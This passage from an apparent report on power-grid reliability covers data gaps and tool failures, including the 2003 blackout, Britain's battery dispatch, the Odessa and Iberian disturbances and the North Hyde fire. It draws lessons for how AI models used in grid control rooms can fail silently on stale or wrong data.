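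Some limits on data access are legal, so better sensors or software cannot remove them. US rules separate a utility's energy trading from its transmission business to stop it from using inside information against competitors. Xcel's traders, the main users of the forecast, therefore could not see the live output of competing wind farms, even though the data existed elsewhere in the company.

### How Britain's control room passed over batteries

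Good data and a good choice of plant help little if operators cannot send instructions in time. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the grid by paying power plants and batteries to raise or lower their output. Batteries are often the cheapest option, but the control room frequently "skipped" them for more expensive ones. Hinton and Whittaker (2023) described the problem in *Balancing Mechanism Skip Rates*, written for Arenko, a battery software company with an interest in greater battery use. NESO itself accepted in *Defining, measuring, and addressing skip rates* that smaller units faced difficulties in this market.

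Suppose operators need 400 megawatts within a few minutes. They can send one instruction to a large gas plant or eight to batteries of 50 megawatts each. If each instruction takes 30 seconds, instructing the batteries takes four minutes, and an operator under pressure may reasonably choose the gas plant. In December 2023, the system operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform, whose bulk dispatch function can send instructions to many batteries at once. The platform uses conventional optimisation software, so this example illustrates the infrastructure an AI model would need, not how well AI performs.

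By March 2024, weekly battery dispatch had risen by 47%, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy*, and about half of the battery volume was going through the new platform. For the periods before and after the launch, the consultancy LCP Delta calculated how often the control room skipped batteries' offers to raise output. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) gives later figures.

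| Period | Battery skip rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 93% (offers only) | LCP Delta |
| January to July 2024 | 83% (offers only) | LCP Delta |
| January to June 2025 | 49% | ESS News |
| January to June 2026 | 38% | ESS News |

The 93% and 38% rates were calculated by different methods, so they cannot be compared directly. The data that NESO has published since December 2024 exclude batteries that could not have helped because they were behind a congested part of the grid. This exclusion lowers the rate without any change in the control room. The choice of method matters a great deal. For example, an industry letter had put the rate for November 2022 to May 2023 at 80%, well below LCP Delta's figure for 2023.

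The fall in the share of offers skipped, from 93% to 83%, is the fairest comparison of the periods before and after the launch. The share the control room did not skip rose from 7% to 17%. Modo Energy (2025) points out that a "30-minute rule", which let the control room instruct batteries for longer at a time, took effect in March 2024. That rule could also explain part of the fall. It is less likely to explain the 47% rise in dispatch, since most of the weeks that figure covers probably came before the rule.

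In the later period, the skip rate for all technologies also fell, by 9%, so some of the improvement was not specific to batteries. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, NESO's director of system operations, Craig Dyke, credits many changes, including better data, and says no single one explains the progress. He also reports that battery dispatch has grown by more than 1,000% since the platform went live. A growing battery fleet would also increase dispatch, so that figure alone is weak evidence of the software's effect.

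Manual instructions were a bottleneck because the control room has to act so often. It took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, an average of nearly five a minute. Besides faster software, operators need to know how much energy each battery has left. Without this information, even an ideal AI dispatcher might choose a battery that is about to run out. GC0166, a change to Britain's grid rules, is meant to supply it, and NESO's action plan lists the change as the way to remove limits on battery dispatch.

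### AI in control rooms since 2025

In Texas, ERCOT uses machine learning to make hourly forecasts of how full its batteries will be, which depend on knowing how full they are now. If a battery last reported 80 megawatt-hours of stored energy, then lost its communication link and discharged at 50 megawatts for an hour, it would have 30 megawatt-hours left. That is enough for 36 more minutes at the same rate, but a forecast based on the old value would show 96. If the battery can hold 100 megawatt-hours and charge or discharge at up to 50 megawatts, its stored energy after an hour without data could be anywhere from 30 to 100 megawatt-hours, so a cautious fallback would use 30.

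ERCOT uses a partly machine-learned tool to find pricing anomalies. Stale inputs matter less for this tool because it checks results and does not operate equipment. If it failed, staff could fall back on the older rule-based checks, as long as ERCOT kept them running, but they would find some errors later, which would cost money.

Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, one of the utilities that added a safety margin during Elliott, is also moving toward AI-driven forecasts in a partnership with Google. A more capable model may learn more from the same historical data, but that data will still contain few examples of extreme cold at Christmas. The utility would be wise to keep the margin until the new forecasts have performed well in a severe winter.

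ERCOT was more cautious about large language models, which it had suggested as advisers in emergencies. In August 2025 it listed their weaknesses as missing safety guardrails, little training data about power systems and poor adaptation to physical laws, and it recommended expert oversight. The models have improved considerably since then, but they still need redundant measurements to catch a frozen reading.

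There is little public evidence about how the newest control-room tools handle stale inputs, and many utilities may not know themselves. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted on them and why. After a bad recommendation, such a utility could not tell whether to retrain the model or repair a communication link. To find out, the utility would need to have stored with each output the model's version, the readings used, their ages and any substitutes for missing values.

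## Incidents in which monitoring software lost its inputs

The most detailed record of a control room working with failed tools comes from the blackout of 14 August 2003, which involved only conventional software. American and Canadian investigators reconstructed that afternoon almost minute by minute from computer logs and phone recordings. According to the *Interim Report* (2003) on its causes, the blackout affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

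The control rooms of FirstEnergy and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) lost track of the grid that afternoon, for separate reasons. FirstEnergy was a utility that ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio, and MISO was the reliability coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy and neighbouring utilities.

### Two lines missing from a state estimator

MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and used the results for contingency analysis, although it considered both tools still under development. At about 12:15 the estimator returned a solution with an unacceptably large error. It was treating an out-of-service 230-kilovolt line as in service because nobody had yet linked the line's status signal to the program.

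An analyst corrected the status by hand, and by 13:07 both tools had produced good results. While looking for the fault, the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the estimator automatically, but forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

MISO's staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the timer, but the estimator failed again. At 14:02 a tree had knocked out the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio. That line was in PJM's territory, and its status did not reach MISO's estimator automatically either. An engineer suspected the line, but at 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said it was in service. The engineer kept trying to get a solution with the line in service for another 20 minutes, until MISO phoned PJM and learned that the line was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41.

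The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered only because the wrong record stopped the estimator from solving, so MISO could not check northern Ohio either.

MISO also had a simpler tool that monitored selected groups of lines. This tool kept running, but its model did not include the loss of FirstEnergy's first line at 15:05, so it predicted no overload if the next line failed. MISO had received the signals showing that the first line's breakers had opened, but its software displayed them as breaker operations, and operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They did not discover until that evening that the line had failed.

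### An alarm system that stopped without warning

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to learn when something had changed. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program had apparently stalled on one event while new data piled up behind it, and the energy management system (EMS) had no alarm for a failure of that program. The rest of the EMS kept collecting correct measurements and passing them to MISO and the neighbouring utility American Electric Power. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same measurements by searching through their displays, but they did not know that they needed to.

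The server running the program failed at 14:41, and a backup took over all its software, including the stalled program. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Many pens on the control room's paper charts drew straight lines at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

The server failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not check with the operators, who could have told them that no alarms were arriving.

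| Time | Control rooms | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | MISO's estimator is switched off | Stuart-Atlanta line fails |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm | |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | Neither control room notices the line failure | FirstEnergy's first major line fails at 44% of its rating |
| 15:32 | MISO sees an overload and phones FirstEnergy four minutes later | Second line fails at 88% of its rating |
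| 15:41 | MISO's contingency analysis works again | Third line fails at 93% of its emergency rating |
| 16:06 | MISO's tools have been running automatically for two minutes | Sammis-Star line fails and the blackout spreads |

The first three FirstEnergy lines all failed because they touched overgrown trees.

Other companies tried to warn FirstEnergy. American Electric Power phoned at 14:32 about a shared line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators could see no sign of this and did not pursue it. When American Electric Power called again at 15:19, a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarm and therefore no apparent problem. The lack of alarms led American Electric Power to dismiss its own relay data, which was correct, as a "fluke".

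### What the investigators blamed

Just before the first FirstEnergy line failed, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. The investigators therefore ruled out earlier conditions, such as low voltages that morning, as direct causes. They also found that the loss of FirstEnergy's automatic generation control, which ran on the failed servers, had no apparent effect on the blackout.

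Investigators of the August 2003 blackout listed the lack of working tools as one of several causes. FirstEnergy had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to voltage problems, and it had not kept trees away from its lines. It did not routinely use contingency analysis even when its computers worked. It also had no procedures for telling operators that a tool was down or for properly testing a tool after a repair. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and argues that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose". Blaming the alarm program would arguably be just as unhelpful.

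Even with working software, FirstEnergy might not have prevented the blackout, because its operators would have had to be willing to black out part of a city. After the first line failed, the company had 30 minutes under the rules to make the grid secure again, but the second line failed after 26. The investigators' simulations suggest that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service. By 15:46 the company would have had to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts, and it may already have been too late.

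### How often control rooms lose these tools

Smaller failures of this kind are common. Companies reported 521 EMS events to NERC between October 2013 and April 2019, or about eight a month. Under the definition in use this year (ERCOT, 2026), a failure counts as an event if a control centre loses monitoring or control for at least 30 continuous minutes and this degrades its ability to make the decisions that keep the grid reliable. The counts therefore leave out failures as short as the one in 2003, when both of FirstEnergy's servers were down for 14 minutes.

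NERC breaks down the 220 events from 2018 to 2020 by the function that failed. The table's last column is an inference about what an AI model would have lost.

| Function lost | Events | Probable effect on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation or contingency analysis | 103 | Loses the estimated state but still receives raw telemetry |
| SCADA | 77 | Loses most live inputs |
| Remote terminal units | 25 | Loses readings from the affected substations |
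| Data links between control centres | 13 | Loses readings from neighbouring grids |
| Automatic generation control | 2 | Loses few inputs or none |

A comparison with Canada suggests that the 2019 reporting rule accounts for part of the fall in reports. The rule did not apply in several provinces, and reports from Canadian reliability coordinators rose from four in 2018 to nine in 2020, while reports from their US counterparts fell from eight to two. These numbers are small, and NERC also attributes the fall to real improvements, such as round-the-clock support teams that fix many problems within the 30 minutes.

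NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), which has the newest full-year figures, counts 42 events in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend is still downward. In 27 of the 42, a control centre completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. Failures of state estimation or contingency analysis rose from six to ten, mainly because companies now model more of their neighbours' grids, which exposes them to wrong data about equipment they do not own. MISO had the same problem with the Stuart-Atlanta line.

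From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC puts the availability of these systems at 99.992%, or about 42 minutes of outage a year. Some failures last much longer. In one case in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, a break in a communication path cut off data from remote substations for eleven and a half hours.

Software faults caused the most events over the five years, followed by communication and maintenance problems. NERC's earlier analysis had listed management and organisation as the leading cause, but the two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns why systems failed rather than what failed. In some of the 2024 events, for example, operators worked at one control centre while their servers ran at another, and the faults that cut the connection included an expired software licence that someone should have been tracking. Outside communication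 companies were involved in only 13 of the 231 events.

More recent regional figures suggest that the problem continues. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, recorded nine significant events in the last quarter of 2025, three of which were losses of monitoring or control. *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA between 2021 and 2023*, from Australia's market operator, AEMO, reviews a series of incidents that affected SCADA in the country's National Electricity Market, as well as incidents and practice abroad.

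### When the backup fails too

Control centres keep spare servers and second sites as backups, but switching to them can itself cause an outage. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (25 June 2026) lists a new lesson titled "SCADA Failover Event" and another about telecommunications lost because of poor oversight of a contractor.

In the failover at FirstEnergy, the backup server took over the program that had stalled on the main server. A spare machine protects against broken hardware, but not against faults in software or data that both machines share. An AI model copied to a backup server would keep any flaw it had and receive the same bad readings.

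*Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (NERC, 2018) describes a company that moved its SCADA system from its alternate control centre back to its primary one. The transfer interrupted data circuits run by a telecommunications provider, and operators could not monitor part of the grid for more than 30 minutes. In 2023, another company lost monitoring after a failover between two firewalls stopped partway.

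PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a failure in which the link between two control centres broke, two servers both acted as the main one, and their databases stopped matching. An AI model connected to either server could have received a complete set of readings without any sign that the other server had a different set.

Automatic recovery can also make an outage longer. NERC's *EMS Recovery Strategy* describes a brief loss of communication with one critical program, which caused every server and workstation to restart. Operators could neither monitor nor control their grid for 47 minutes. By contrast, NERC's *SCADA Failure Resulting in Reduced Monitoring Functionality* (2013) reports that frequent practice of recovery plans and software hosted at several sites helped limit another outage.

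### Visible and silent failures

MISO's state estimator reported a large error at 12:15, and by 13:00 an analyst had found the missing line and obtained a good solution. The tool that monitored selected lines gave no warning and kept producing results from an outdated model of the grid. Both were conventional programs, so using conventional software does not guarantee a warning. NERC notes that outdated grid models can lead to "unsolved or incorrect solutions", and operators may not notice the incorrect ones.

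A learned model is likely to fail without giving a warning unless its developers add a check. When line 2-3 in the earlier three-bus triangle is open but recorded as closed, least squares estimates the wrong flows, but J, which measures how badly the estimates fit the readings, far exceeds its limit, which gives a warning. A neural network trained only on examples with all three lines closed could easily return similar flows, because it would have learned that the flows on lines 1-2 and 2-3 add up to the flow on line 1-3. It would not give a warning.

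The network's developers could calculate J too, by comparing its estimates with the readings. This takes very little computing time, but it needs redundant meters and a rule for what happens when the test fails, such as hiding the estimate or showing it with a warning. Without such a rule, operators can miss even a visible failure. In several of the Canadian events, operators learned late that a tool had stopped working because alarms were badly configured.

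Wrong data on one line in southern Ohio left MISO without estimates for its whole region, including northern Ohio, where that line hardly mattered. A learned estimator might still have given roughly correct flows for northern Ohio and shown operators that FirstEnergy's grid was becoming insecure. In the 103 events in which state estimation or contingency analysis failed, a model that used raw telemetry could in principle have served as a backup.

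How useful an AI backup would have been depends on why the state estimator failed. If a server crashed or the calculation failed for numerical reasons, the readings and records could still be good, and so could the model's answer. If the estimator failed because a line was missing from the records, the model might have the same wrong information. It would then be least reliable in some of the cases where operators had nothing else to use. A utility that wants such a backup should test it on recorded state estimator failures as well as on ordinary days.

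The alarm failure at FirstEnergy is relevant to AI tools that alert staff only when they find something wrong. If a model that looks for failing transformers sends no alerts for a week, the transformers may be fine or the model may have stopped receiving data. Staff can distinguish the two with a regular test signal. If FirstEnergy's system had generated a test alarm every five minutes, operators could have noticed a missing alarm by about 14:20, which was 45 minutes before their first major line failed.

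Some control rooms already have a "heartbeat", a signal that should keep changing while the computers are working. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) describes an operator who saw that the SCADA heartbeat had gone flat during a software change. Staff stopped work and switched back to the other site. FirstEnergy's paper charts had also gone flat, but nobody was using them to check whether the computers were working. For an AI model, a test should follow a known input all the way to the operator's screen, because a program can be running without doing its job.

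Operators can also catch a silent error by measuring its effects. In 2023 a company updated its grid model, and a translation error caused its automatic generation control, which was conventional software, to keep running and send invalid instructions to power plants. The company noticed because of an abnormal area control error, which is the difference between a company's actual and scheduled exchange of power with its neighbours, adjusted for frequency. A learned controller would need a similar separate check, ideally one that could halt it before a person had worked out the cause.

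### Why most of these failures caused no blackout

None of the 220 events from 2018 to 2020 or the 42 in 2024 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. This record is the best argument against treating every gap in monitoring as an emergency. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion can safely lose any single line or power plant, so it will usually keep running for an hour without a state estimator. Operators can also phone power plants and neighbouring control rooms, send staff to substations or move to a backup site.

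The 262 events without harm are reassuring, but they do not rule out rare disasters. If the events are independent and similar, the chance of harm in each is probably below about 1.1%, which at 42 events a year would still allow roughly one harmful event every two years. The true rate may be far lower. But an outage is most dangerous when lines are failing at the same time, and the 262 events may include few or no such cases.

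NERC's figures also cover only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they would leave out a tool that gave slightly wrong answers for a month if nobody found out. They are therefore better evidence that operators can manage without a tool they know has failed than that they can cope with one that misleads them. In 2003 FirstEnergy's operators still had phones, working telemetry and neighbours who kept calling, but they made little use of them because they thought their alarms were working.

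AI could weaken these fallbacks if staff stop practising with the older tools. NERC already recommends drills in which operators work without the EMS and its decision-support tools. A company that adds an AI model could switch it off on a quiet day as part of those drills. It could also run a simulation in which the model receives frozen data, and measure how long the operators take to notice.

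## Incidents in which sensors, equipment models or records were wrong

During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy had correct measurements, but its software did not bring them to the operators' attention. Software can also work as designed but use data that do not match the equipment, because a measurement, record or simulation model is wrong. In other cases, nobody has collected the data, or nobody acts on correct data. Better sensors would help with only some of these problems.

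| Incident | What relied on the data | Main problem with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation across the eastern US grid, January 2019 | A conventional turbine controller | Wrong voltage measurement |
| San Bruno gas pipeline explosion, September 2010 | A utility's risk assessment | Wrong pipe record |
| Odessa solar disturbances, May 2021 and June 2022 | Conventional simulation models | Missing or wrong inverter settings |
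| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Grid operators and investigators | Unmeasured small generators and missing recordings |
| North Hyde substation fire, March 2025 | A maintenance process | Correct warning that nobody acted on |

### A turbine controller with a failed voltage input

At 3:44 a.m. Eastern time on 11 January 2019, power began to swing across the entire eastern grid of North America. The source was a single steam turbine in Florida that had a failed connection in one of its potential transformers, which scale voltage down for measurement. According to NERC's *January 11 2019 Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), the swings continued for about 18 minutes, until the plant operator took the turbine out of service by hand.

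The turbine's controller compared the power coming from the steam with the electrical power leaving the generator. A controller of this kind cuts the steam when it calculates a large surplus, because a turbine can spin dangerously fast if its generator suddenly loses its connection to customers. In this case there was no surplus. NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019) shows that the measured output was only two-thirds of the real output. This would be expected if the voltage reading for one of the generator's three phases had dropped to zero, because total output is the sum of the power on all three.

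The controller presumably cut the steam, restored it when the apparent surplus disappeared, and then cut it again. The power swung once every four seconds, close to a rate at which the eastern grid naturally oscillates. Small pushes at that rate add up, so a fault at one plant could disturb the whole grid.

Ordinary telemetry can miss such an event. A SCADA system that reads a line's flow every four seconds would sample a four-second oscillation at the same point in every cycle, so the flow would appear steady. The reliability coordinators detected the oscillation with faster readings from PMUs, but they misidentified its source at first, and the hotline between them was down.

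A learned controller with the same voltage input would have received the same false reading and, like the simple voltage controller with the frozen sensor, would have relied on it while changing the grid. A basic check could have helped in either case. If one phase shows no voltage while its current and the other two phases look normal, the sensor is most likely broken. The controller could then have ignored that input and alerted the plant's staff.

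### A welded pipe recorded as seamless

A sensor fault like the one in Florida becomes apparent as soon as the controller reacts to it, but a wrong record can go unnoticed until the equipment fails. On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas transmission pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes, according to a presentation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2011), which investigated the accident.

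Immediately after the pipe failed, PG&E told investigators that it was seamless. The company relied on its electronic mapping system, the main source of information about how its pipelines were designed and built. But the pipe had split along a lengthwise seam that was plainly visible in the wreckage.

PG&E had installed this section during a relocation project in 1956. The NTSB found that it met no known pipeline specification and that quality control at the time had missed visible defects. The mapping system came decades later, and its entries for a buried pipe could be no more accurate than the paperwork they were based on.

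The record mattered because pipeline companies choose inspection methods according to the threats they expect on each section. Seamless pipe has no lengthwise weld, so a company relying on the record would not expect defects in one. It could then choose a method that finds corrosion but not weld defects, and the results would give it no reason to doubt the record.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes an inadequate pipeline safety programme that failed to detect the defective section and repair or remove it. The wrong record was only part of the problem, as poorly planned electrical work at a terminal had raised the gas pressure before the rupture. Regulators had also exempted existing pipelines from pressure testing, which the NTSB believes would probably have revealed the defects. Pressure testing is valuable here because it does not depend on accurate records of the pipe.

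The safety staff of California's utility regulator accused PG&E of failures in data gathering, threat identification and risk assessment, and of choosing the wrong inspection method for this section of pipe. PG&E's *Integrity Management* (2012) replies that these claims rest on "an ideal view" of what such a programme can do, shaped by what everyone learned from the accident. That is a fair point about the weld, which was underground and which nobody who trusted the record had reason to suspect. It is a weaker defence of the record, because a company can compare a sample of its database with construction documents, or with pipes dug up for other reasons, without knowing which pipe will fail.

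A machine-learned risk model would have received the same wrong entry and would probably have given the pipe a low risk of weld failure. Later corrections could make such a model worse. If a company corrects the records only of pipes that fail, pipes marked "seamless" will appear in the training data never to have had a weld failure. The model would then predict an even lower risk for pipes with that label, although some of them are welded. To avoid this, developers would have to train on the records as they stood before each failure, or the company would have to check pipes that have not failed as well.

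### Solar plants that shut down without warning

Engineers call solar, wind and battery plants inverter-based resources because they connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that turn their output into alternating current. A solar plant's behaviour depends on hundreds of software settings, and grid operators need a simulation model with the correct settings to predict what the plant will do in an emergency.

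At 11:21 a.m. on 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit. A breaker cut off the fault within three cycles, or 50 milliseconds, and voltages recovered almost at once. Power plants are supposed to ride through such a brief dip by staying connected. But according to NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), solar plants up to 200 miles away reduced their output by 1,112 megawatts. The gas plant lost 192 megawatts and wind farms lost 36. The grid's frequency fell to 59.817 hertz, and reserves had to replace the lost output.

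The solar and wind plants' own controls and protection had reduced their output; the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid. At one 152-megawatt plant, every inverter shut down because its software lost track of the timing of the grid's voltage, which an inverter must follow to feed in current. Elsewhere, inverters fed in current that pushed up the voltage after the fault, then switched off because the voltage was too high.

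At another plant, a breaker disconnected 25 inverters because a relay had measured a frequency of 57.5 hertz, though the real frequency was never near that low. A sudden jump in the voltage wave during a fault can look like a change in frequency if the relay measures over too short a time. Much like the Florida turbine, the relay correctly applied its rule to a false measurement.

None of ERCOT's studies of faults like this one had predicted the loss, partly because planners mostly use simplified models. These models advance in steps of a quarter of a cycle, about four milliseconds, and leave out the fastest controls. NERC and Texas RE list nine causes of solar shutdowns in this and earlier events. The simplified models can accurately represent only one of them, while detailed simulations of the voltage wave can represent eight.

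ERCOT had detailed models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but it had received most of them before it introduced stricter requirements, and it had not validated them. Its standard tests on the simplified and detailed models did not reproduce several plants' shutdowns. The models apparently lacked protection that manufacturers had built into the inverters and that plant owners could not change.

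ERCOT also used these models in quarterly studies that informed some of the limits its operators follow each day. An operator could therefore have kept the grid within every limit without knowing that a routine fault might cut solar output by over 1,000 megawatts.

This is a particular problem for AI because researchers often train neural networks on simulated faults. A network trained on ERCOT's models to predict whether the grid would survive a fault would have wrongly learned that these solar plants stay connected. It could have scored almost perfectly on further simulations from the same models, and only recordings of real faults could have exposed the error.

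Those recordings were often missing or too coarse. At some plants, the most detailed data had one reading every one or two seconds, far too few to capture a 50-millisecond fault. At one plant, six of 90 inverters stopped producing power and the staff could not say why, because they did not have "enough knowledge on site" to get the data. Most solar plant owners did not know that their equipment had reacted abnormally until a grid organisation contacted them. NERC had already published four reports on similar events in California since 2016, as well as guidelines that covered many of the same problems, but plant owners had not fully adopted the guidelines.

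In June 2022 another fault near Odessa caused solar plants to shut down unexpectedly, this time on a larger scale.

### Four versions of the same settings

By 2024, NERC had analysed ten large disturbances in which inverter-based plants across the United States unexpectedly reduced their output by a total of nearly 15,000 megawatts. It asked plant owners for their settings to find out how common inaccurate models were. So few replied by the September deadline that it allowed two more months. Many owners had to get the information from manufacturers or consultants. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) describes similar data from an earlier request as "fundamental equipment information" that owners should have kept.

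NERC (2025) compared the settings that owners reported from the field for 150 plants with the owners' model files and with the shared models used to study each of the continent's large grids. The table shows how often the settings matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Owner's model file and shared grid model | Field and shared grid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency changes | 87% | 84% | 87% |
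| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low frequency at which the response starts | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High frequency at which the response starts | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The models usually had the simple on-off setting right, but most of their numerical settings did not match those at the actual plants. For example, a plant's low-voltage setting might make it change its output current when the voltage falls below 90% of normal, while its model uses 80%. In a dip to 85%, the real plant would change its current but the simulated plant would not, so every later step of the simulation would start from the wrong current.

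Owners also entered their model settings in a form, and NERC compared these entries with the model files. For the low-voltage setting, the entries matched the files 93% of the time, but the field settings matched the files only 38% of the time. A utility that compared only the form with the files would have concluded that its data were accurate. Both can contain the same error if they were copied from the same document, so the check has to include the equipment.

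The true error rate could be lower than the rate in the table. Owners reported the field settings, and some of their reports may be wrong. Some mismatches may also come from people writing the same setting in different forms, since a "droop" of 5% and a "gain" of 20 describe the same response to frequency. The true rate could also be higher, because the comparison includes only owners who supplied usable data, and those who could not may well have worse records.

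Texas has had smaller disturbances recently, and none of the ride-through events reported there in 2025 reached 500 megawatts, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). One year without a large event is weak evidence that the models have improved, because the size of an event also depends on where the fault happens and how sunny it is. The minutes still list wrong frequency measurements during faults as a reason plant controllers kept turbines and inverters from operating properly.

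Data centres are creating a similar gap in models of demand. *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, from MRO, the regional reliability body for much of central North America, warns that large electronic loads can destabilise the grid if they suddenly disconnect during a disturbance. If a 500-megawatt data centre switches to its own batteries when the voltage dips, the grid has 500 megawatts too much generation, and frequency and voltage rise. A model that treats the centre as ordinary demand would keep it connected and fail to predict the rise. RTO Insider's *NERC Level 2 alert* reports that NERC asked companies about such loads in 2025 and found that most had not met its recommendations.

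### Unmeasured generators in the Iberian blackout

ERCOT knew which large solar plants were on its grid and could ask their owners what had happened, but Spanish grid operators had far less information about rooftop panels and other small generators. On 28 April 2025 at 12:33 p.m., continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people were affected, some for as long as 16 hours. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

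Generators and other equipment keep voltage from rising too far by absorbing reactive power, a part of alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Spain's large renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so a plant that halved its output also halved the amount it absorbed. The voltage then rose, and other plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed it higher.

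This began at about 12:32. Large renewable plants reduced their output by around 500 megawatts. Smaller wind and solar units cut another 208 megawatts, for reasons the panel had still not identified after almost a year of investigation. Net demand on local networks also rose by about 317 megawatts, which the panel attributes partly to rooftop solar systems that switched off because of high voltage.

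Because grid meters record only net demand, an operator cannot easily tell a shutdown of rooftop solar from an increase in consumption. Grid operators did not monitor most systems below one megawatt, so the investigating panel had to rely on inverter manufacturers for evidence that rooftop systems had switched off.

The three main disconnections that followed were much larger and involved bigger plants, removing 355, 727 and 928 megawatts within about 20 seconds. Even if all of the 208 and 317 megawatts came from unmonitored generators, they equal only about a quarter of the 2,010 megawatts lost in those three steps. The unmonitored generators helped push the voltage up, but they do not explain the blackout by themselves.

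The panel also found that overvoltage protection at some of the larger plants disconnected them at voltages that the rules required them to withstand. In some cases it acted without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. A simulation that used the required settings would therefore have overestimated how much generation would stay connected. The Odessa incident was similar, except that the rules there had not set a limit.

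Investigators also had trouble getting recordings. Portugal and France supplied their data promptly, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports "significant difficulties" with several local network and generating companies in Spain. Some of the information was still missing when the panel published its first, factual report in October 2025. It is not clear how much of it was never recorded and how much companies were slow to share. New sensors would solve only the first problem. The final report recommends a permanent arrangement for sharing data, so that investigators do not have to negotiate after each event. It also calls for urgent study of how small, unmonitored generators behave.

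Live data on every rooftop would probably not have saved the grid that day. Only 78 seconds passed between 12:32:00 and the last of the three large disconnections. Operators had equipment in reserve that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive-power margins could have prevented the cascade. Better information would have been most useful in the preceding months, when companies could have corrected the settings and planned for larger margins.

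An automatic controller, learned or conventional, could have reacted within those 78 seconds. But developers would have had to train a learned controller on simulations, because there was no data from a past blackout of this kind. If those simulations used the plants' required settings instead of their real ones, the controller would have learned that the grid could safely run at voltages at which plants were about to disconnect.

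### A moisture reading that nobody acted on

Correct data about a transformer at North Hyde substation in west London had been available for more than six years before the transformer caught fire in March 2025. The fire cut power to 71,655 homes and businesses, according to Modern Power Systems' *Root cause of North Hyde substation fire*, and Heathrow Airport closed because it had lost some critical systems.

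NESO, which reviewed the incident for the government, traced the fire to one of the transformer's bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry high-voltage conductors through its metal casing. Moisture had most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit, which ignited the transformer's oil. An oil sample taken in July 2018 had shown a high moisture level in one of the transformer's bushings.

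National Grid Electricity Transmission, the owner, had a policy for responding to a reading that severe. Watt-Logic's *North Hyde transformer fire report* (2025) quotes NESO's finding that staff recorded the reading but did not follow the policy, and that the company's controls did not detect this later. The Energy Institute adds that the company deferred basic maintenance in 2022. An ordinary visual inspection would not have revealed the damage, because it was inside the bushing and investigators found it only when they took the remains apart.

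The company had an instrument, a correct reading, a record of it and a rule for interpreting it, but its governance failed. Governance is the part of readiness that covers who must respond and who checks that they have. An AI model that predicts equipment failures could have ranked this transformer as the most likely to fail, but the company's own policy already required action after the 2018 reading. Another warning would have helped only if it had reached someone with the authority and time to do the work.

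A simple program could have caught the missing step by searching each week for readings above the limit that had no completed repair or follow-up test, and sending them to a manager until somebody closed them. This requires no machine learning, but the laboratory results and maintenance records must use the same name for the same bushing. Otherwise, the program could report completed work as missing or match a repair to the wrong transformer.

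The case also shows how maintenance history can distort a model's predictions. Suppose developers train a model to predict whether a bushing will fail within a year of a given date. The North Hyde bushing would supply several examples of high moisture followed by a year without failure, and only one followed by a fire. Bushings that engineers repaired promptly after a high reading would add more examples without failure. Without the repair records, the model could learn that high moisture is fairly harmless, partly because engineers repaired some bushings before they could fail.

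### No investigated case involving machine learning

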